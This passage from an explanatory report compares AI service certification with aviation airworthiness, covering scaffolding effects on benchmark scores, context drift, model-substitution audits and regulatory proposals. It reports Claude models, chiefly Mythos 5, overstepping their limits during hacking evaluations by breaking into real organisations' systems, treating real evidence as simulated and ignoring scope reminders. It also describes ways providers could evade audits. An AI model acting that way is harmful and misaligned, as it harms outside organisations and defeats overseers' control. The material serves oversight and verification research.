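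Kapoor and colleagues also found a benchmark whose instructions conflicted with the scaffold's. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the model could not find the information, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Models sometimes explained in the answer field why they had not answered, which lowered their scores. An operator who adds a system prompt to someone else's scaffolding could easily create the same kind of conflict.

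In December 2025, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. The leaderboard's own scaffold for it was CORE-Agent. The scores in the table come from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
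| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The newest of these models looked worse than its predecessor with CORE-Agent but far better with Claude Code. It also cost about half as much, $87 for the whole benchmark compared with $169 on the leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. After the team corrected some grading errors, the score rose to 95%.

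The exact percentages correspond to 35 and 19 tasks out of 45. That gap is too large to be chance, although the nine-point difference for Opus 4.1 could be. The leaderboard's team was unsure of the reason. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models and hindered better ones.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no such gap for the same model. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally runs Opus 4.5 in a simple loop where the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Claude Code did better than this loop in 50.7% of the resampled versions of the data, which is nearly a tie. Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, also gave GPT-5 no significant advantage over METR's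 own scaffold. Since a simple loop did as well as Claude Code here, CORE-Agent was probably a poor match for Opus 4.5.

### Separating scaffolds from luck

Most comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so some of the difference in scores may be luck. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged setup gave scores up to six points apart. In their own experiment, they ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with network access blocked, and repeated many of the runs without changes.

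On the 45 hardest tasks of a software repair benchmark, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although one sends about 20 times as much standing text as the other.

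Some combinations of model and scaffold did perform badly. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply reaches its maximum length, whereas Claude Code does. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. But with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

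*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models under three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model's share is probably small because the three models were close in ability. Despite the scaffold's small overall share, one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one scaffold than under the other two.

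The scaffold affects token use much more than it affects success rates. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models under three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most eight points. They also found that each scaffold had a typical pattern of failures that stayed the same when they changed the model.

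### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

The choice of scaffold hardly mattered for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's experiment. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of three runs under Claude Code, 37 under mini-SWE-agent and 38 under OpenCode, and the cost differed by 8%. Its predecessor, Opus 5, stayed within one task of its usual score when the researchers removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line or used a year-old version of the program.

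Weaker models seem to depend more on how well the scaffold matches the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared five models on a benchmark of research questions. In one subset of its data, a scaffold that clearly improved the reference model's results worsened those of Haiku, Anthropic's small model. But in a second subset, the scaffold had almost no effect on the reference model, so the result is somewhat fragile.

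CORE-Bench is the main evidence against a shrinking effect, because the most capable model there had the widest gap. It also shows that a scaffold can become outdated as models improve. Even a good model's score depends on how well the model is connected to its task. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

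These results suggest that scaffolding's effect on success rates is shrinking when all the scaffolds are competently made and properly connected. The benchmarks count solved tasks, so they provide little evidence about safety. A few lines of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, and these studies give no evidence that better models are immune to bad instructions. Permissions probably become more important as models improve, since a more capable model can do more with the same access.

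### A test environment with an open connection

Configuration and weights both contributed to Anthropic's most serious incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by an outside partner, connected to the internet.

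The open connection was an installation fault. The environment did not match its description, and neither company knew. Someone who tried every route to the internet before the tests began would probably have found the connection, much as an inspector checking installation conformity finds the wrong software version in an aircraft. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

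The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Every run that used them had this flaw, so it was a design defect in the test. When Anthropic replayed part of Opus 4.7's run, the model went on to engage the real system in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice from the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

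Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) put most of the blame on the setup, calling the first three cases closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and was most concerned about Mythos 5, which kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not.

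When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then replayed the run with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. At one decision point, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the unauthorised step about as often as before. It abandoned that step only when a line in the output explicitly placed the system on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

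To separate the model's effect from that of its surroundings, Anthropic built a simulation of the situation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. All the models faced the same kind of scenario, so most of the difference must come from the weights. The absolute rates are less reliable, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only when they treated at least part of the situation as fake, which it was.

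Training records support the view that this was a design defect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that were impossible to finish within the rules, with rewards for accepting this and stopping. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. Every copy of the released version had the same tendency, whatever network it was on.

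The defect could also appear without the installation fault. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Isolating a test environment protects outsiders, but if a regulator accepted isolation as the whole remedy, the same weights would remain in service elsewhere.

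### Drift within a long session

A running agent's condition can change, as an aircraft's can, even though its stored weights stay the same, because its behaviour depends on everything in its context, including its own earlier work.

Anthropic measured this by adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It inserted the reminder into the Mythos 5 run, near the points where the model had gone out of bounds.

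| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction was still in the context after three turns, unchanged, but the model's own continued activity had made it less effective. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. These were extreme situations in which the model had already gone far in the wrong direction, so a reminder may stay effective much longer in ordinary work. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a system prompt that the model reads once, at the start of a task with hundreds of steps.

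The model's answers about its situation also drifted. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% early in the run, later fell almost to zero, then jumped back to about 40% after a *compaction*, in which the scaffolding replaces a long history with a shorter version. So how the scaffolding shortens the history can change the model's judgement, for better or worse. The Claude Code bug was a cruder example, since it removed reasoning that the model needed.

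Some scaffolds never shorten the conversation history. In one of Liu and Han's runs with mini-SWE-agent, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the conversation had exceeded the model's context window. An operator can treat such limits like maintenance intervals by restarting the agent after a set number of steps or regularly repeating its most important instructions.

### Agents that keep notes

Many agents also keep notes and information about users between sessions. An assistant that saves five notes a day has about 900 after six months. By then, a thousand copies that began with the same weights, prompt and tools will each have a different set of notes.

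Anthropic's measurements show that a model can read the same evidence differently depending on what comes before it. Stored notes also come before the user's request, so they may have a similar effect. Suppose an airline's assistant once waived a fee for a passenger during a storm and noted that waiving fees settles complaints quickly. If the scaffolding adds that note to every later complaint, the assistant may start to waive fees in good weather. Each later waiver can produce another note, which strengthens the habit. Anthropic's measurements cover sessions of hours, so they don't show how fast an agent drifts over months.

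This assistant could pass every conformity check and still be in poor condition, like the aircraft that stood beside the sea for six years. A developer can't detect this by testing before release, because the notes do not exist yet. An engine control's calibration table also differs from unit to unit. The factory can check that table once, but the notes keep changing.

An inspector can therefore no longer learn about all the copies by testing one, and she has to go back to sampling units. The rule of three now applies to assistants instead of runs. If she picks 60 of the 1,000 assistants at random and none fails, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of them are in a failing condition.

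Inspecting an agent's condition is still much easier than inspecting a wing. She can copy the notes exactly, load them into a second copy of the service, and test it as often as she likes without disturbing the original. She can also run the same prompts through a copy with no notes, and any consistent difference must come from the notes.

Repair is fairly easy too. Deleting all the notes returns the assistant to its original condition, but also erases what customers have told it. To keep the useful notes, the operator can search for the cause by testing the assistant with half the notes at a time. This takes about ten rounds if a single note among 900 is responsible, and longer if several notes cause the problem only in combination.

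## How can an inspector tell whether a running service matches what was approved?

A hash identifies a file, but hardly anyone who uses an AI service can see the file. They send text to an endpoint and get text back. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors are usually in the same position and can't control how the service samples its answers or see its logs.

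An inspector can read a part number from an aircraft's avionics computer, but asking a model what it is is much less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to tell three other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, which made the models identify themselves correctly much less often. Even without that instruction, models asked for their size or precision gave a reliable answer less than 5% of the time.

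### Swapping the model after the test

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme for the most capable AI models, based mainly on the FAA's type certification. The paper describes *model substitution*, in which a company gets one model approved and then deploys another, perhaps a modified version of the first. Salvador rates unsanctioned deployment, which includes substitution and secret use inside the company, as a "deep" challenge, meaning the scheme cannot succeed without significant further work on it.

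Salvador cites Volkswagen as a cautionary example. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators false or incomplete technical explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators the truth. Comparing one car with another would not have exposed the fraud, because the cheating was part of the design.

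An AI provider could do something similar with a few lines of code. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the advertised model, but send all other requests to a cheaper one. It could also use the cheaper model for only a random share of requests, which would make the substitution harder to detect.

A mismatch can also be an accident, like the routing error that sent up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Accidents are easier to catch because nobody is trying to hide them. A check that catches accidents may fail against a provider that knows how it works.

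### Comparing two sets of answers

An inspector who can see only a service's text output can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the approved model. Comparing single answers is of little use because a model that samples at random rarely gives the same answer twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from the trusted copy.

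The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collected an average of ten continuations per fragment, each up to 50 tokens long, from each of the two sources. The similarity score for two continuations was the number of positions where both had the same token. A rule like this for scoring the similarity of two texts is called a *string kernel*.

The scores go into a measure of distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

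MMD = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose the trusted copy writes "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", while the endpoint writes "a cat lay down" and "a cat lay still". Within each sample, the two texts have the same word in three positions. Across the samples, the four possible pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both samples came from the same model, the MMD would be close to zero.

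Even if the endpoint runs the approved model, the MMD between the two samples would seldom be exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold. To set it, Gao and colleagues drew both samples from the trusted copy 1,000 times and recorded the MMD each time. An endpoint fails if its MMD is higher than about 95% of those values.

The test's median *power*, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, including quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three-quarters of those between certain Llama models. It was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

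In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from Meta's reference weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although the size of the difference doesn't show its cause or whether the answers were worse. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters a model's outputs.

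### What later audits found

The models in that audit are now obsolete, and later work has exposed weaknesses in the test. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have by chance.

Providers also differ in legitimate ways that make testing harder. They choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeating words and default system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the 2024 test to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, the adapted test never detected a provider that swapped the model on 10% of them.

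*API-TAIL* proposes a different method, in which the inspector runs each reply through her own copy of the approved model and measures how improbable the reply's tokens are. An unusual temperature or system prompt makes the whole batch somewhat more or less improbable, while a substitute model that answers only some requests adds a few very improbable replies. The inspector therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the replies whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

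The researchers tested this on 26 endpoints with no sign of substitution and on artificial mixtures of real responses. When 10% of the responses came from a substitute, the method detected it in 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of simulated audits across the four main tests. None of the 26 endpoints failed more than 6.9% of its audits. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, running on the developer's own platform with default settings, the method detected none of the 10% mixtures, even with 400 requests.

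These error rates matter when an inspector has many services to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 endpoints swap the model on a tenth of requests, and the audit flags 69% of them and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 14 dishonest endpoints and 49 honest ones. The inspector can use these flags to decide which services to examine next, but they would be a poor basis for withdrawing a certificate.

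Sometimes the difference is too large for ordinary variation to explain. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the three resellers audited.

Zhang and colleagues also used *fingerprinting*, which sends carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed. They treat a match with some other model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they note that a pass is weak evidence of what an endpoint will serve the following week. The resellers tested, most of which hide their owners' identities, are an extreme group, so this failure rate is weak evidence about established providers.

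Even an honestly run endpoint can pass requests to several services. Li and colleagues calculated that sending each request to a suitable provider could cut the cost of using one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with using the developer's service. An inspector who tests such an endpoint is sampling several companies' services at once, and the mix may change during the test.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

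An inspector with a copy of the weights and some help from the provider can ask the more precise question of whether the approved model would have written a particular reply.

Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time, while the inspector already has the finished reply and can process all its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput of generation.

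Their method also removes most of the randomness. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can generate the same ones.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the first token should be chosen. If the provider returned the second, the gap is 0.2, which a small rounding difference might explain. A gap of 4 would be much harder to explain. The inspector limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from machines she considers acceptable.

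More than 98% of tokens typically matched exactly, so most of the evidence comes from the few that differed. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights when the inspector accepted several hardware setups. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered service looked worse than a batch from an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the service | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
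|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit attention cache | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 56% | 62% | 77% |

When the inspector used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

A provider can supply stronger evidence by recording some of the model's activations as it generates text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the last layer every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The inspector recomputes these values and counts how many have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale.

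The unchanged model produced at most 28 mismatches out of 128 when run on different processors and software, and Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. A different model produced at least 125. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply produced at least 67, so this check can catch a changed system prompt. However, the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

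A dishonest provider can also get around the activation check by writing the reply with a cheap model, then running the finished text through the approved model to get the right activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching activations show only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. The shared-seed check covers how the text was generated, so they recommend using both checks where the stakes are high.

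An inspector can apply either check to just a sample of replies. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model partly on computers it did not control. The project used TOPLOC to check those computers' work and could pick replies at random without the computers' owners knowing which. If a provider alters 1% of its replies and each check is conclusive, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered reply, by the rule of three. The provider must record its evidence before it learns which replies the inspector has picked.

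Random checks of real traffic also help against a Volkswagen-style deception, because the provider has no test question to recognise. But the inspector has to read customers' conversations.

Karvonen and colleagues tried a simpler version on five public endpoints for a small Llama model in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A provider could cheat on this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

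Recomputation requires the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed commercial models. A regulator might be able to, since *Certified Safe* proposes an agency with full access to the trained model. In principle, a provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right calculation, which the inspector could check without seeing the weights. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model.

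### A chip that signs for what it loaded

*Hardware attestation* lets an inspector examine the machine instead of the answers. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change. As the service starts, the hardware hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hashes with a secret key protected by the chip. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

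Attestation extends model signing from a stored file to a running machine. The inspector needs only the approved hashes, so a developer can keep its weights secret. A provider gains nothing by randomly substituting another model if every reply has to come from an attested machine. To ensure that, the customer's connection must be encrypted with a key that only the machine's protected area holds. Otherwise, a provider could show the inspector one approved machine and answer its customers from others.

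NVIDIA has built this protection into its Hopper and Blackwell processors, according to Cai and colleagues. They tested it on one Hopper processor running a Llama model with eight billion weights. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. The test did not cover groups of connected processors, which leading models run on.

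Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against substitution, but it works only if providers choose to offer it. Someone also has to establish what the approved software does, which is why the paper calls for open-source components. The inspector also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

A valid attestation doesn't show that the service works properly. If Anthropic's TPU servers had offered attestation in August 2025, it would have been valid despite the compiler bug, because the servers were running the software Anthropic intended. A chip that calculates wrongly can also sign a correct list of what it loaded. The system prompt and scaffolding are often on the operator's own computers, which an attestation from the model's server doesn't cover.

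Frequent updates also make matching difficult, because changing one line of the serving software changes its hash, even if every answer stays the same. The regulator would need a list of approved combinations of software and weights, and someone would have to decide what goes on it.

### How much difference to allow

An inspector who compares or recomputes outputs has to allow for harmless numerical noise, and that allowance may also let through a small but real change. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, accepting several kinds of hardware was enough to hide the wrong sampling temperature. *API-TAIL* deliberately treats services that advertise 8-bit weights as honest. This is reasonable for a customer who wants to know which model is answering, but less so for a regulator who approved only the 16-bit version.

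Aircraft drawings also set tolerances, but engineers base them on how much deviation the structure can withstand. The inspector of an AI service usually bases her tolerance on how much acceptable machines differ from one another, which does not show how much difference is safe.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a change they consider harmless, such as an 8-bit attention cache, and accepting any service that differs from the approved version by no more than that. But Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that an 8-bit cache can weaken a model's refusals, so a regulator who followed the suggestion could pass a service with that fault.

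A stricter limit could reject services that use the correct weights and settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used program, run with the correct weights and settings, differed from their reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. They left it out of the main comparison and say that users must decide whether to accept such differences. A regulator who enforced the stricter limit would reject that program too, without any evidence that its answers were worse.

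The regulator can avoid much of this problem by approving particular combinations of hardware and software and requiring batch-invariant code, which makes results repeatable. The inspector can then look for an exact match, as she would with a part number. The provider loses some speed and some freedom to choose its machines. If a provider keeps that freedom, the inspector could test refusals and other critical behaviours through the live endpoint, mixing the test requests with ordinary traffic so they are hard to recognise.

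However precise a check on a running service is, its result goes out of date faster than an aircraft inspection's. After a conformity inspection, an aircraft keeps the same parts unless a mechanic changes them, and the mechanic must record the change. A provider can change what runs behind an endpoint between two requests. Random checks therefore have to continue for as long as the service runs, and attestation has to cover each new connection.

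None of these methods helps if the company uses an unapproved model only internally, because outsiders have no endpoint to test. An employee could still tell regulators, as one did about Volkswagen's defeat devices. *Certified Safe* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and suggests considering rewards for them.

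## What should a certificate for AI attach to?

An inspector can check a running service against an approval only if the approval identifies what should be running. A type certificate does this for an aircraft, but an AI service is harder to specify because several companies may share control of it. A regulator could attach the certificate to the model, the finished service, the company that trained the model, or the model plus a list of permitted configurations.

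### Certifying the model

The model is the easiest of these to identify, because a hash picks out one file exactly. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and a dangerous tendency in the weights reaches every service that uses them. Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes a Federal AI Administration that would approve the model itself, but not the products that other companies build on it. The scheme would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.

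The developer would need the regulator's permission before training. Its application would describe the architecture, the data and the security of the data centre. It would also predict the model's test scores at several checkpoints, each within a tolerance. Salvador expects developers to predict carefully, because a high prediction would make them pay for unnecessary safety measures and a low one could get the training run paused. The regulator's board could halt the run if a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much more.

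These predictions would give an inspector a tolerance for the result, which a training recipe lacks. The inspector could use them to detect a failed run, or a model far more capable than its developer expected. But average scores hardly differ between runs of the same recipe, so the predictions would be little help in identifying which harmful prompts a particular model fails to refuse.

While training continues, the regulator and the developer would write a list of requirements and plan the tests. The idea comes from the FAA, which adds *special conditions* when an aircraft has features that the standard rules don't cover. The Airbus A380 had 32, including one about the stairs between its decks. In Salvador's example for AI, a model turns out to be able to browse the web on its own, and the regulator might then require it to follow *robots.txt*, the file that lists which pages a website's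 owner wants automated visitors to leave alone.

A model that meets the requirements would get a *deployment card* stating where and how the company may deploy it. Any other deployment would be illegal. A developer whose model fails a requirement could ask for a narrower card instead of retraining, since a model for trusted employees might face fewer rules on bias than one for the public. Aviation regulators do something similar when they approve a light aircraft but forbid pilots to fly it in icing conditions.

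After release, the developer would tell the regulator before fine-tuning the model to fix a problem. It would then repeat a sample of the tests, with more tests for a bigger change. Even if the model hadn't changed, the developer and the regulator would periodically retest it with the newest scaffolding, because a better scaffold can make the same weights more capable. So even a certificate for the model has to take some account of what surrounds it.

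Salvador keeps a form of production certification but applies it to data centres. The regulator would rate each site by the attackers it could withstand, and a more capable model would need a more secure site. This makes sense because AI models can be copied perfectly, so their regulator has more reason to worry about theft than about the poor duplicates that concern an aviation regulator. But security doesn't guarantee conformity, since a secure data centre might still run the faulty compiler that affected Anthropic's models in 2025.

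### Certifying the deployed system

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) rejects the model as a starting point. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To be sure that a model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

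Disinformation works in much the same way. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They also want outside testers to spend less effort on whether anyone can misuse a model, since someone always can, and more on warning defenders about new capabilities.

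The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help.

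Later evidence supports the reply. In Anthropic's 2026 simulation, Mythos 5 acted harmfully far more often than Opus 5 in similar surroundings. Models are also given more context than they were in 2024. An agent that writes a fraudulent email and builds the web page it links to has both parts of the fraud in its context, though a careful criminal can still split the work between two accounts.

Accidents are a stronger reason to certify the deployed system than misuse is. The two Grok failures, the decline of Claude Code and the faults in Anthropic's serving stack all began outside the weights, so a certificate for the deployed system could have covered them, but one for the model would not have. A certificate for the deployed system would resemble an airworthiness certificate, because the operator would hold it and it would apply to one installation.

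However, an airline is badly placed to judge a model it didn't train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive would arise during training, and that users generally can't detect or deal with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the paperwork for users. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments from many companies that used AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered a company that only advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

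That bill regulated uses of AI and did not create a certificate, but a system certificate could have a similar problem. If a thousand operators used the same model, each would need its own approval, and each approval would repeat many of the same tests.

### Licensing the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply mainly to the companies that build the most powerful AI. In their example, it would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They don't say how strict the rules should be, but they mention possibilities ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face.

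Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the difficulty of saying what a new model is, because developers fine-tune, combine and scaffold the models they already have. A strict definition would require a company to make a full disclosure after every small adjustment, while a loose one would let it make an important change without telling anyone. They would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it trains, stores or deploys. The company would also disclose any decision likely to add substantially to a system's capabilities or to the risk of severe harm, whatever it called the change.

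They are just as doubtful about measuring computation. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, so a setting outside the weights changes what they can do. It is also unclear how to count operations when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, because the regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice.

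Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because its provider can change it at any time. Rules for the whole company can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

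The nearest aviation equivalent to a developer licence is the production certificate, but the FAA also approves a design for the manufacturer to follow. A developer licence would give an inspector nothing to compare with the model behind an endpoint. A $1 billion threshold would also exclude most companies that host other people's models and nearly all companies that write prompts and scaffolding for those models.

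Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two other ways a company could fall outside the rules. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to deal with that in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller firms. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and argue only that the leading firms would still need their own rules.

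Regulating companies has supporters in Washington. Lawfare has published a proposal for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law, and it says the executive branch is actively considering such a body.

### Certifying a model with limits on its configuration

An AI certificate could set operating limitations, as a type certificate does. It would identify the weights by their hash and list the configurations in which companies may run them. Salvador's deployment card is a step in this direction. A fuller list would also include the approved quantized files, the number formats for activations and the attention cache, the combinations of chips and serving software, the allowed ranges for settings such as temperature, and the permissions that scaffolding may give the model.

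Some of these limits would work better than others. An aircraft's maximum speed is a useful limit because the forces on a wing grow fairly smoothly with speed, so a test near the limit is good evidence about slower flight. Permissions can also be roughly ordered. An assistant that can only read bookings can do less damage than one that can also change them, so tests at the higher level also provide evidence about the lower one.

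Precision has no such order, since the best 3-bit version of one model outscored its worst 4-bit version, so the list has to name particular files. System prompts are even harder to list, because one line can change the answers completely and nobody can list every acceptable sentence. The certificate could instead require operators to run a fixed set of tests before using a new prompt, applied to the complete text that their software assembles.

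The regulator would also need to test combinations of model file and serving stack, since a quantized file might be safe on one stack and unsafe on another that also compresses the attention cache. Similarly, how dangerous the A320's software fault was depended on its surroundings.

This is affordable if the list is short. Suppose it allows three quantized files, four combinations of chips and software, and three levels of permission. That makes 36 configurations. If the regulator names five critical behaviours and wants 2,700 prompts for each, the whole programme takes

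36 × 5 × 2,700 = 486,000 runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 tests cost a little under $2 a run, and at that price the total would be about $900,000. Simple questions cost far less than the agent tasks in those tests. No aircraft maker could test every combination of options so cheaply. But each new option multiplies the number of combinations, and a service with dozens of feature flags, as Codex had, would have far too many to test. To get this kind of certificate, a company would have to give up much of its freedom to vary the product.

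A regulator that kept a list of approved serving software would have to accept some delay. Providers update their software often, and a list that took months to amend would leave customers with old bugs. Large hosting companies could pay for tests that small ones could not. The regulator could reduce the delay by automatically approving updates that exactly reproduce a set of reference answers and requiring new tests only for the rest.

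### Four changes to an airline's assistant

The four approaches differ most clearly when a deployed system changes. Suppose a regulator has approved a model at 16-bit precision. A hosting company runs it, and an airline has written a system prompt and scaffolding that let the assistant change bookings but not move money. The hosting company then switches to a 4-bit version and later to another make of chip. The airline rewrites its system prompt and gives the assistant access to payments so it can issue refunds.

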